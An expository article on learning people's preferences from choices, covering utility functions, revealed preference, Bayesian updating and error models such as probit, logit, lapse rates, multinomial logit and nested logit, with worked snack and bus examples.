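# Learning a person's preferences from choices among sets of options: likelihoods for chosen and rejected items when people make errors

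## Choices, hidden values and the problem of contradictory data

Preference learning means working out what people value from the choices they make. Economists do this with shopping records, online shops with clicks, and AI developers with people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. In each case the learner, which may be a researcher or a computer program, cannot observe the person's values directly and has only a record of what was on offer and what the person chose.

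Someone at a snack table can choose from an apple (a), a brownie (b) and a bag of crisps (c), and she takes the brownie. The three snacks make up the *choice set*, A. The snack she keeps forms the *chosen set*, C(A) = {b}, and the snacks she leaves form the *rejected set*, R(A) = {a, c}. A *choice function* is a rule that gives a chosen set for every choice set she might face. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) uses the example of a laptop shopper who may keep several laptops because one is fast and another is light. Such choices need separate rules, so for now the person keeps exactly one item.

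The rejected set matters as much as the chosen one. If the table had held only brownies, taking one would be no evidence of liking them. Benavoli and colleagues take a rejection to mean that the person strictly prefers at least one other option in the set, though she need not say which. If she picks only the brownie, we know she prefers it to both the apple and the crisps.

### When numbers can stand for preferences

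The learner assumes that the person's choices come from a hidden *utility function*, u, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person values more. If u(b) = 3, u(c) = 2 and u(a) = 1, she takes the brownie whenever it is offered, and otherwise the crisps.

Not every pattern of preference fits such a function. Here x ≻ y means that the person strictly prefers x to y. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) give the standard result from economics in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. When the number of options is finite, a function u can represent the preference, with u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y, if and only if the preference meets two conditions.

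- Asymmetry: if x ≻ y, then it is not the case that y ≻ x.
- Negative transitivity: if x ≻ y, then for any other option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y, or both.

The second, less obvious condition is that if she prefers the brownie to the apple, the crisps must be worse than the brownie, better than the apple, or both. This rules out preferring the brownie to the apple while having no preference between the crisps and either of them. People do have preferences like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can taste the difference between the first and the last. Somewhere in the row there will be a cup that a drinker can't tell from either of two others, although she clearly prefers one of those two to the other.

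It is easy to see why the two conditions are enough. Score each option by counting how many options the person likes less than it. Suppose she does not prefer x to y. Then by negative transitivity anything she likes less than x she also likes less than y, so x cannot score higher than y. Now suppose she does prefer x to y. By asymmetry she does not prefer y to x, so the same argument shows that x scores at least as high as y, and x gets one further point for y itself. The count is therefore a utility function. (Infinite sets of options need some extra mathematical conditions.)

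Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the snack preferences, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1, because any scores that keep the same order predict the same picks. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal*, meaning that it records the order of the options but not the distances between them. Error-free picks among snacks therefore can't show whether she likes the brownie a little more than the crisps or vastly more, however many picks the learner sees. The distances affect the learner's predictions only once it assumes that people make more mistakes when two options have similar scores.

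### Revealed preference

The idea of inferring values from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the theory of *revealed preference* in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain it with a shopping example. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Her choice set is every bundle she could afford, and her rejected set is all of those except the one she bought.

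Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference applies asymmetry to purchases. If a consumer has revealed a preference for x over y, she must never reveal one for y over x. Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom in 1950 to chains of purchases, which must not form a cycle. Both men assumed that the economist could observe the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at any prices. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and showed that, for a finite list of purchases, a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's condition is necessary and sufficient for some utility function to fit the list. An economist can therefore use a shopper's receipts to check whether she behaves as if she had a utility function.

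Samuelson wanted to define preference as choice, with no mention of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted this definition. A learning method that allows for mistakes can't use it either, because if preferring the brownie just means taking it, then taking it can never be a mistake. A choice can be an error only if the person has a preference separate from the choice, which the hidden utility function represents.

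Afriat's condition also gives only a yes or no answer. Usually many utility functions fit the same receipts, and the condition does not rank them by probability.

### Learning by crossing off rankings

Probability theory does rank them, and with three snacks we can do the calculation by counting. Only the order matters, so if we ignore ties, there are six utility functions to tell apart, one for each ranking of a, b and c.

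The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each ranking before seeing any choice. If the learner has no reason to favour any ranking, each gets 1/6. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed choice if a particular ranking were the true one. For a person who never errs, it is 1 if the ranking puts the picked option above everything else in the choice set, and 0 otherwise. The *posterior* is the learner's probability for each ranking after seeing the choice. By Bayes' rule, it equals the ranking's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all six rankings so that the posteriors add up to 1.

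| Ranking, best first | Prior | Likelihood of picking b from {a, b} | Likelihood of picking b from {a, b, c} | Likelihood of picking a from {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Say the table holds only the apple and the brownie, and she takes the brownie. Three rankings are consistent with this choice. The products sum to 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, so each of the three ends up with probability (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3. An option that has been chosen once is also more likely to be preferred to options that were not on the table. The probability that she prefers the brownie to the crisps, for example, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because two of the three remaining rankings put b above c.

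If she takes the brownie from all three snacks instead, only two rankings remain possible, with probability 1/2 each. The brownie is certainly her favourite, but the order of the apple and the crisps is as uncertain as before. In general, if all rankings are equally likely at the start, one choice from n options rules out all but 1/n of them. A larger choice set can therefore make a single choice more informative, but only if the learner thought she might choose one of the extra options. If it already knew that she likes crisps least of the three, adding them to the set would give it no extra information.

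The learner must also record the choice set correctly. Suppose her true ranking, from best to worst, is crisps, brownie, apple, but the crisps have run out, so she takes the brownie. If the learner wrongly records that all three snacks were available, it will rule out her true ranking, even though she made no mistake.

### From rankings to functions

Counting rankings soon becomes impractical, since ten options already have 3,628,800 of them, and a list of rankings can't represent how similar the options are. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) put the prior on the utility function itself. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the utilities of any finite set of options jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the utilities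 of any two options move together, and the usual kernels make this correlation strong for similar options and close to zero for dissimilar ones. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* illustrates the effect with a function measured at three points, where the uncertainty shrinks near those points and stays the same far away from them.

Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this for choices with a heating example. An imaginary householder, Alice, has a hidden utility for each temperature from 10 to 25 degrees and answers 19 questions about which of two temperatures she prefers, none involving 18 degrees. With their kernel, the prior correlation between utilities is about 0.80 for 19 and 20 degrees, about 0.41 for 18 and 20, and almost zero for 10 and 20. After 19 answers, the posterior is still inconclusive about whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, the posterior probability that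 she does is close to 1, although she has never been asked to compare the two. The same logic applies as with the snacks. Alice answers without error, so any function that disagrees with one of her answers has a likelihood of zero, and the posterior is what remains of the prior.

### One contradiction is enough

Suppose the woman at the snack table chooses the brownie on Monday, when crisps and an apple are also available. On Tuesday the crisps have run out, and she chooses the apple over the brownie.

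If the picks are independent once the ranking is fixed, the likelihood of both together is the product of their separate likelihoods, which we get by multiplying the last two columns of the table above row by row. Each row contains at least one zero, so all six products are zero. Their sum is also zero, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The learner therefore has no posterior, rather than one that matches its prior or is split between a few rankings. This would happen even if the learner had seen a thousand consistent choices before the apple was chosen.

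Choices can contradict each other even when no pair of snacks is repeated. Taking a over b, b over c and then c over a has the same result, because no ranking fits all three choices.

Allowing for ties does not solve the problem. If she values the apple and the brownie exactly equally, she might take either. But as Benavoli and Azzimonti point out, exact equality between two different options has probability zero under the usual kind of Gaussian process, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is still zero. A prior that gave ties some weight would avoid the division by zero, but the learner would then infer from one careless pick that she is certainly indifferent between the two.

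A mistaken choice is worse when it doesn't lead to a contradiction like Tuesday's, because nothing then reveals the problem. Suppose the apple is her favourite and she chose the brownie on Monday by mistake. After Monday, the learner has a valid posterior that gives probability 1/2 to each of two rankings, both of them wrong. The true ranking has probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it, since zero times anything is zero.

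This problem matters in practice because people often contradict themselves. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then chose between pairs of them. They chose the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of trials. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects faced one of their earlier choices a second time and decided the same way in 70.8% of cases. The test was hard because the options were almost equally attractive, but reversal rates of up to a third are common in such research. If each repeated choice had a 70.8% chance of matching the original, independently of the others, a record with ten repeats would have about a 3% chance of containing no contradiction.

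Judgements of AI output appear similarly inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Even when they had first called one reply much better, they preferred it again only 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be people who switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a person who scored the same AI reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The more widely used datasets of human feedback seldom include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so contradictions of this kind don't show up in them.

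People can contradict themselves without making a mistake. Benavoli and Azzimonti list three common sources of contradiction: options too close to tell apart, random noise in how good an option seems at the moment of choice, and several conflicting utilities, as when Alice wants one temperature for exercise and another for rest. A person's values can also change. In the snack experiment, 60 of the pairs came up twice, and Zylberberg and colleagues found that people were less likely to repeat their choice the more trials lay in between. Independent noise on each trial would not produce that pattern. They propose that choosing itself changes the values. In their model, each choice raises the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents on average and lowers the other's by the same amount.

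Under an error-free likelihood, a slip, a near-tie and a change of mind all put a zero in the product, so the cause of a contradictory choice makes no difference. The likelihood therefore has to change. Chu and Ghahramani start from the same rule of ones and zeros, then soften it to tolerate noise, so that a surprising choice makes a utility function less probable without ruling it out.

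## Error models for a choice between two options

An *error model* replaces those ones and zeros with a formula for how often a person picks the better option. The four standard formulas for a choice between x and y all use the *utility gap*, u(x) − u(y), but each relates it differently to the chance of a mistake.

| Model | Probability of choosing x over y | Why choices go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if the gap is above δ, otherwise 0 (with "cannot tell" as a third answer) | Small gaps are imperceptible |
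| Probit | Φ(gap/σ) | Normally distributed noise |
| Logit | 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)) | Gumbel-distributed noise |
| Constant lapse rate | 1 − λ/2 if the gap is positive, λ/2 if it is negative | Now and then the person picks at random |

### The just noticeable difference

The threshold model comes from *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956), which drops the assumption that people can perceive any difference in utility, however small. A person prefers x to y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, where δ is the *just noticeable difference*. If the two utilities differ by δ or less, she answers that she cannot tell.

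This model accounts for the row of coffee cups. If the drinker dislikes sugar, each grain lowers her utility by one unit and δ is 50, she can't tell cup 1 from cup 40, or cup 40 from cup 80, but she prefers cup 1 to cup 80. Each preference she states puts a lower limit on the utility gap between two cups, and each "cannot tell" answer puts an upper limit on one.

The threshold doesn't help with real mistakes, though, because the likelihood is still always zero or one. Many data sets also have no "cannot tell" button. Benavoli and Azzimonti put the same 19 questions to their imaginary householder, Alice, under two models. With δ = 0.025, she gives 17 preferences and can't tell 15 degrees from 19, or 19 from 21. When she has to answer every question and errs according to a probit model, she gets only those two pairs wrong.

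### Probit

In the probit model, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((u(x) − u(y))/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. When u(x) and u(y) are equal, the person picks each option half the time. They pick the better option 69% of the time when u(x) and u(y) differ by 0.5σ, 84% at σ and 98% at 2σ. As σ shrinks towards zero, the model approaches the error-free rule. For any σ above zero, every choice has positive probability, so the learner's posterior is always defined.

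The idea goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares samples of handwriting and sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair. He explained that the impression each sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer names whichever sample seems better at that moment. He did not allow "equal" as an answer. He defined the scale of excellence as the one on which impressions follow a bell curve, and did not claim to have discovered that they do.

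His general formula divides the gap by √(s_x² + s_y² − 2r·s_x·s_y), where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two impressions and r is the correlation between them. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes r positive, and the shared part of the noise cancels out of the comparison. Contrast lowers r, since one very fine sample can make the other look worse. In the simplest version, both impressions have the same standard deviation s and r is zero, so the divisor is √2 × s.

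### Two readings of probit, and one convention for σ

Benavoli and Azzimonti distinguish two psychological explanations that lead to this formula. In the first, limited discernment, each option has a fixed utility, and the person can make a new error in each comparison, with errors more likely when the utilities are close. In the second, noisy perception, the person perceives each option's utility with noise, as in Thurstone's account.

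For a single comparison, modelling noise on each option and modelling noise on the comparison as a whole differ only by a factor of √2, which is a common source of confusion. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each option, the formula has √2σ in the denominator. If σ describes the comparison as a whole, as in the choice model of Benavoli and colleagues, the denominator is just σ. Here σ always means the number that divides the utility gap, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each option corresponds to σ = 1.41. At a utility gap of 1, the person picks the better option 76% of the time if σ = 1.41 and 84% of the time if σ = 1.

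These accounts differ more when the same option appears in several comparisons. Suppose a woman values a brownie, an apple and a bag of crisps equally, and she compares the brownie with each of the others. If each comparison has its own independent noise, the brownie wins both with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If she instead forms one noisy impression of each snack and keeps it throughout, a favourable impression of the brownie helps it in both comparisons. It wins both when its impression is the best of the three, which has probability 1/3.

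If a person's error about an option lasts across comparisons, a learner that treats the errors as independent counts the same error as evidence more than once. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons between temperatures, with one lasting noise value per temperature. A probit model with fresh noise in each comparison fitted the noise as preference and gave estimates with far too little uncertainty. Multiplying probit terms is safe if the person forms new impressions of the options each time, which is more plausible for choices on different days than for 80 questions in one sitting.

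### Logit

The logit model is the same as the noisy perception model, except that the noise on each option follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of choosing x over y is then 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). The rationality coefficient β corresponds to 1/σ, so a higher β means fewer errors.

The formula has a short derivation. Take β = 1, and let g_x and g_y be the two noise terms. The person chooses x when u(x) + g_x is larger than u(y) + g_y, which is the same as e^(−u(x)) × e^(−g_x) being smaller than e^(−u(y)) × e^(−g_y). If g is a standard Gumbel variable, then e^(−g) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Multiplying it by e^(−u(x)) turns it into the waiting time for an event that happens e^(u(x)) times per minute. The person therefore chooses x if the x event comes first, and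 the probability of that is x's share of the total rate, e^(u(x))/(e^(u(x)) + e^(u(y))). Dividing the top and bottom by e^(u(x)) gives the logit formula. (The race works equally well with more than two options.)

Benavoli and Azzimonti trace the Gumbel version to Luce's work of 1959, three years after his threshold model. In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) describes the two models as different theories of imperfect utility discrimination, both with a lasting influence on economics. The logit form is still used for choices between gambles. For example, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses Gumbel noise and takes the gap to be the difference between the gambles' expected utilities.

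With β set to about 1.7/σ, logit and probit probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point, so using ordinary errors to tell the two models apart would take a very large number of choices. When the gap between the options is large, however, the models' probabilities of a mistake differ by a large factor.

### Lapses

In the last model, the chance of an error doesn't depend on how good the options are. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a person who usually picks the best option but sometimes "trembles" and picks at random from all the options. The paper traces this model to Harless and Camerer (1994). If λ is the probability of a lapse, she picks the worse of two options with probability λ/2, because a random pick is right half the time.

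Some economists, such as Carbone and Hey in *Which Error Story is Best?* (1999), define the error rate as the probability of picking the wrong option, so their 10% error rate corresponds to a lapse rate of 20%.

On its own, the lapse model implies that a person is as likely to err between a brownie and a plate of gravel as between two similar brownies. It is more believable when combined with another model. Combined with probit, it gives a probability of choosing x of (1 − λ) × Φ(gap/σ) + λ/2, which accounts for both mistakes on near-ties and misclicks.

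### Two choices against one

Suppose the woman takes the brownie over the apple twice and the apple over the brownie once. How strongly does this favour the brownie?

Under probit with σ = 1, we can compare a gap of 0.5 in the brownie's favour with an equal gap in the apple's favour. If the brownie is better, each choice of it has probability 0.691 and the choice of the apple has probability 0.309, so the likelihood is 0.691 × 0.691 × 0.309 = 0.148. If the apple is better, the likelihood is 0.309 × 0.309 × 0.691 = 0.066. The likelihood ratio is about 2.2 to 1 in the brownie's favour.

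With a constant 10% chance of picking the wrong option, the likelihood of the same three choices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the person prefers the brownie and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if they prefer the other option. The choices now favour the brownie by 9 to 1.

A fixed 10% error rate amounts to assuming that she finds every comparison fairly easy, since under probit an error rate that low requires a gap of at least 1.28σ. If she actually likes the two snacks equally, this assumption misleads the learner. Any three choices between them split either 3–0 or 2–1, so a learner who starts out undecided will always end up at least 90% sure that she prefers one of them.

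### One careless choice

The constant error rate looks better when the mistake is large. Suppose x is better than y by 5 units, and the person picks y because she wasn't paying attention. The table gives the natural logarithm of the probability of this slip, and of a similar slip at a gap of 10. The last column shows how many correct choices between x and y the learner must see, in addition to the slip, before the evidence favours the true gap of 5 over a gap of 1.

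| Model | Slip at a gap of 5 | Slip at a gap of 10 | Correct choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, σ = 1 | −15.1 | −53.2 | 77 |
| Logit, β = 1.7 | −8.5 | −17.0 | 40 |
| Logit, β = 1 | −5.0 | −10.0 | 13 |
| Probit, σ = 1, with a 2% lapse rate | −4.6 | −4.6 | 17 |

Under plain probit, the slip has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. A gap of 1 makes it about 550,000 times more probable than the true gap does, so the learner will infer that the options are close unless it also sees a great many choices of the better option. If σ is also unknown, the learner can instead explain the slip by raising σ, and will then treat all the person's other choices as unreliable.

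These figures differ because, at large gaps, the log-likelihood of a mistake falls roughly with the square of the gap under probit, but only in proportion to the gap under logit. Logit with β = 1 also penalizes mistakes less partly because it assumes a noisier person, so the table includes β = 1.7, which matches probit at ordinary gaps. Even with β = 1.7, a mistake at a large gap lowers the log-likelihood far less under logit than under probit. With a 2% lapse rate, the probability of a wrong choice never falls below 1%, so the log-likelihood never falls below −4.6, however large the gap is.

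A learner who uses plain probit is therefore the easiest to mislead with a single careless choice, but only when the gap is large. At a gap of 0.5, a wrong choice has a log-likelihood of about −1.2 under probit and does little harm. Adding a small lapse rate fixes the problem with only a minor drawback, which is that the learner responds more slowly to a surprising but sincere choice. With a 2% lapse rate, no single choice can shift the odds between two utility functions by more than 99 to 1. But two independent lapses would produce the same surprising choice twice only one time in 10,000, so a repeated choice is much stronger evidence.

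### What errors reveal

Errors are also useful because they show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, which error-free choices do not. Under probit or logit, a person who picks the brownie over the crisps 69% of the time must like it only slightly more, and one who picks it 98% of the time must like it a good deal more.

Thurstone estimated the gap from the percentage. If the woman takes the brownie over the crisps 69% of the time, the gap is 0.5σ. If she takes the crisps over the apple 84% of the time, the gap is σ. The brownie should then be 1.5σ better than the apple, so she should take it over the apple 93% of the time. The learner can check this prediction against her choices. A constant error rate would make all three percentages the same.

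Estimating the gap reliably from percentages requires enough errors. Thurstone warned that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable guides to a gap. With 100 choices each, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.13σ for a 55% share and about 0.37σ for a 99% share, which rests on a single error. If there are no errors, the choices set only a lower limit on the gap. A hundred choices of the brownie in a row practically rule out a gap of σ, but they favour a gap of 30σ over one of 3σ by only 1.14 to 1.

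*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) fits several error models to people's choices between 24 or 40 pairs of lotteries, using a single number for each person's dislike of risk. The choices of 38 participants exactly match those of an error-free chooser with some fixed dislike of risk. The best fit for these people has no errors, and every value of the number within a certain range fits equally well. The fitting programs stopped at different points in that range, so the estimates differed between models even though the same range of values fit best in each.

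An error rate measures the gap between two options only relative to the noise, and the noise may differ between options. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

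Comparisons between people can be wrong even if the noise is the same for everyone. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines the class of models that economists use most often to estimate attitudes to risk, which includes probit and logit. It proves that for some choices between a safe and a risky option, these models predict that the more risk-averse person will choose the risky option more often.

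Suppose the options are a certain $10 and a gamble with equal chances of $4 and $16. Anne's utility for x dollars is 2√x, and Bob, who is more averse to risk, has utility −1/x. The safe option's expected utility exceeds the gamble's by 0.32 for Anne but only 0.06 for Bob, because his formula produces smaller numbers. With σ = 0.25 for both, Anne takes the safe $10 about 90% of the time and Bob about 59%. A learner could wrongly conclude from Bob's more frequent gambles that he is less averse to risk than Anne.

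### Which model fits people best

Economists have tested these models by giving people the same choices more than once. Carbone and Hey used an experiment in which 80 people answered 100 questions about pairs of gambles, then answered the same 100 again several days later. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters picked one question at random and paid participants according to their answer. Carbone and Hey compared a constant error rate with normally distributed noise, which they call white noise. They had to combine each with a theory of what people want from a gamble, and tried nine. They fitted every combination to each person's answers from the first session, the second session and both together, which made 4,320 fitted models.

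After a correction for the number of parameters, the constant error rate generally fitted better. This is a little surprising, because it is implausible that people err equally often on easy and hard questions. Its true fit may have been even better. Fitting a constant error rate means finding the preferences that leave the fewest choices unexplained, however bad the mistakes are, and the search program was not guaranteed to find them.

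However, individual results differ widely from the average. Carbone and Hey ranked the 18 combinations of theory and error model for each participant. For two of the four people whose rankings they print, the constant error rate took all of the top nine places. For another, white noise took eight of them. Which error model fits better also depends on the preference theory. Under the simplest theory, in which people maximise their average winnings, white noise fitted better for 28 of the 80 participants in the first session and for 40 in the second. Carbone and Hey conclude that it would be misleading to look for one error model that suits everybody.

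Carbone's earlier *Investigation of Stochastic Preference Theory Using Experimental Data* found instead that the constant error rate did not fit particularly well. White noise fit considerably better, and so did a third model, in which the person's preferences themselves vary from one choice to the next.

Researchers can also combine these models. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared various combinations of all three in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, using two samples of 46 people. One reason to look beyond white noise is that it predicts too many mistakes when one gamble is plainly at least as good as another in every respect. People almost always notice this and take the better gamble, even if the difference in utility is small. When the difference is small, a formula that depends only on the utility gap predicts a nearly even split.

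## Picking one option from a larger set

With three snacks on the table, the learner needs a probability for each of them, and the three must add up to 1. The most common formula is *multinomial logit*, which machine learning researchers call *softmax*. The probability of picking option x from the choice set A is

P(x from A) = e^(βu(x)) / Σ e^(βu(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y in A, including x. Suppose β = 1 and the woman's utilities are 3 for the brownie, 2 for the crisps and 1 for the apple. The three exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so she picks the brownie 67% of the time, the crisps 24% and the apple 9%. With only two options, the formula reduces to ordinary logit.

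### Luce's choice axiom

One argument for this formula is based on the choice probabilities and does not involve noise. In 1959, Luce proposed that the odds of picking x rather than y are the same in every choice set that contains both. In the example, the odds of picking the brownie rather than the apple are 7.4 to 1 whether or not crisps are also an option.

If every option has some chance of being picked, the formula follows from the axiom. Let r be any option, and let v(x) be the odds of picking x rather than r when only those two are available, with v(r) = 1. In a larger set that contains r, the axiom gives P(x) = v(x) × P(r). Since the probabilities add up to 1, P(r) is 1 divided by the sum of all the v's, and P(x) is v(x) divided by that sum. If the set doesn't contain r, the formula still holds. With r added, the odds of x to y are v(x) to v(y), and by the axiom they are the same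 without r. Writing v(x) as e^(βu(x)) gives multinomial logit.

The last step only changes the notation. Betancourt (2026) points out in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that adding the same number to every utility doesn't change any probability, and neither does doubling the utilities while halving β. So, as with two options, the learner can only recover differences in utility relative to the noise.

The axiom is also convenient because a learner who knows the choice probabilities for the full set can work out those for any smaller set, and can pool choices from many different sets.

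### Gumbel noise again

The other argument adds independent Gumbel noise to each option's utility. The race used to derive logit for two options then works for any number. The probability of choosing an option is its share of the total rate, which gives the multinomial logit formula.

The converse also holds. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, states that if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, the probabilities take Luce's form only if that distribution is Gumbel (which he calls Weibull). Benavoli and Azzimonti credit the converse to Yellott (1977).

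Normal noise therefore violates the axiom, though only slightly. Suppose the noise on each snack has a standard deviation of 1, and the brownie is 1 unit better than both the apple and the crisps. The woman picks the brownie over the apple 76% of the time, which is odds of 3.2 to 1. When she can choose from all three, she picks the brownie 63% of the time and each of the others 18%, so the odds of brownie to apple rise to 3.5 to 1.

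Multinomial logit can also be derived without noise in the utilities. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who sets her own choice probabilities to maximize her average utility minus a penalty for moving away from some default. If the default is to pick at random, and the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, the best probabilities are multinomial logit. On this account, people make mistakes because careful choice takes effort, and β is high when it takes little effort.

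### From one pick to a ranking

Sometimes the learner sees a full ranking. The *Plackett-Luce* model treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which the person picks her favourite, then her favourite among what is left, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the multinomial logit probabilities for each pick. In the example, the woman picks the brownie first with probability 0.67, then picks the crisps over the apple with probability 0.73, so the probability that she ranks them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

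In the logit model, unlike with normal noise, the probabilities of her successive picks are the same whether she forms new impressions before each pick or keeps the same ones throughout. If she keeps the same ones, her ranking is the order in which the events in the race happen. After the brownie's event, each remaining event has the same chance of coming next as if the race were just starting with only those events, so the second pick also has the logit form.

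As Benavoli and Azzimonti note, the model also works for incomplete rankings. If she names only her favourite, the likelihood is just the first factor.

A full ranking contains more information than a single pick but takes the person more work. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in simulations where a program searched for the best point of a hidden function. The program proposed four candidates at a time and received either a full ranking or only the winner. On average across six test functions, the kind of feedback mattered less than the rule the program used to choose its next candidates.

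### The second bus

Luce's axiom is also called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, because a third option has no effect on the odds between the other two. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* illustrates the standard objection with a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus. Both take equally long, and utility depends only on travel time, so multinomial logit gives each a probability of 1/2. The city then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its colour. All three options have the same utility, so the formula gives each 1/3. This raises public transport's predicted share from 50% to about 67%, even though the commuter has gained only a choice of bus colour.

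This is wrong if the commuter doesn't care about colour. She should drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The mistake comes from multinomial logit's assumption that the noise is independent across options. The noise includes everything the utility function leaves out, such as fares and comfort. The two buses have the same fares and seats, so on a day when one seems attractive, the other does too.

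Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't help. Three options with equal utility and independent, identically distributed noise must have equal chances, whatever the distribution. McFadden, who traces the objection to Debreu in 1960, shows that the problem extends to any model in which the probabilities depend only on average utilities. He replaces the car with a pony and the buses with two bicycles that differ only in colour. People pick the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time, so such a model must give the pony a higher utility than a bicycle. It must then wrongly predict that people choose the pony over a single bicycle more than half the time.

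A learner who ignores this will get both the person's values and her future choices wrong. Suppose the commuter values driving and taking the bus equally, and the learner sees her drive on half of all days and take each bus on a quarter. Multinomial logit fits these frequencies only if the car's value exceeds each bus's by (ln 2)/β, or 0.69 units if β = 1. If the city then withdraws the red bus, the learner will predict that the commuter drives on two thirds of days.

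A Gaussian process prior does not fix the problem either. Its kernel can encode that the two buses probably have similar utilities, but the likelihood still treats their noise as independent.

Sometimes 1/3 is the right answer, as in Betancourt's example of a second bus that shortens the wait or frees up seats, which would lead some drivers to switch. The axiom is reasonable when the options are all about equally different from one another, but it is a poor assumption when some are near-copies, such as a robot's many slightly different paths across a room. People can also violate it for psychological reasons unrelated to near-copies.

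### Repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is to merge the copies into one option before fitting the model, but this requires deciding how similar two options must be to count as copies.

*Nested logit* allows for degrees of similarity. The modeller sorts the options into groups called nests, and the options in a nest share part of their noise. Here the buses form one nest and the car another. The commuter chooses between car and bus with coefficient β, and between the two buses with a higher coefficient, β_bus. If both buses have utility u, the nest as a whole is worth u + (ln 2)/β_bus, because she gets the better of two noisy options. Comparing this with the car's utility, which is also u, gives

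P(car) = 1/(1 + 2^ρ), where ρ = β/β_bus.

The correlation between the noise on the two buses is 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, the buses share no noise and the person chooses the car with probability 1/3. At ρ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.75 and the car's probability is 41%. As ρ approaches 0, the correlation approaches 1 and the car's probability approaches 1/2.

Bierlaire fits both models to 2,544 choices among three flight itineraries, one non-stop and two with a stop. Putting the one-stop flights in a nest gives an estimated ρ of 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. The log-likelihood rises by 21 for one extra parameter, which is strong evidence for shared noise.

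Nested logit still has a simple formula, but the modeller must choose the nests in advance, and each option can belong to only one. A red bus can't be in both a nest of buses and a nest of cheap ways to travel. The log-likelihood can also have several peaks, so a fitting program may stop at one that isn't the highest.

Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed *correlated probit* in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* to avoid the independence property. The noise terms follow a joint normal distribution, and any two can be correlated, so the model doesn't need nests. If the correlation between the two buses' noise terms is 0.75, the car is chosen 42% of the time, almost the same as in nested logit.

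This freedom makes the model harder to compute and adds many parameters. The choice probabilities have no simple formula when there are more than two options, and in 1976 McFadden considered the model impractical for more than four. Simulation methods have since raised that limit, but an unrestricted model with ten options still has 44 noise parameters. McFadden describes a way to reduce this number by letting the person's tastes vary instead. For example, if the weight a commuter puts on privacy changes from day to day, both buses become more or less attractive together. The modeller then needs only one variance for each feature.

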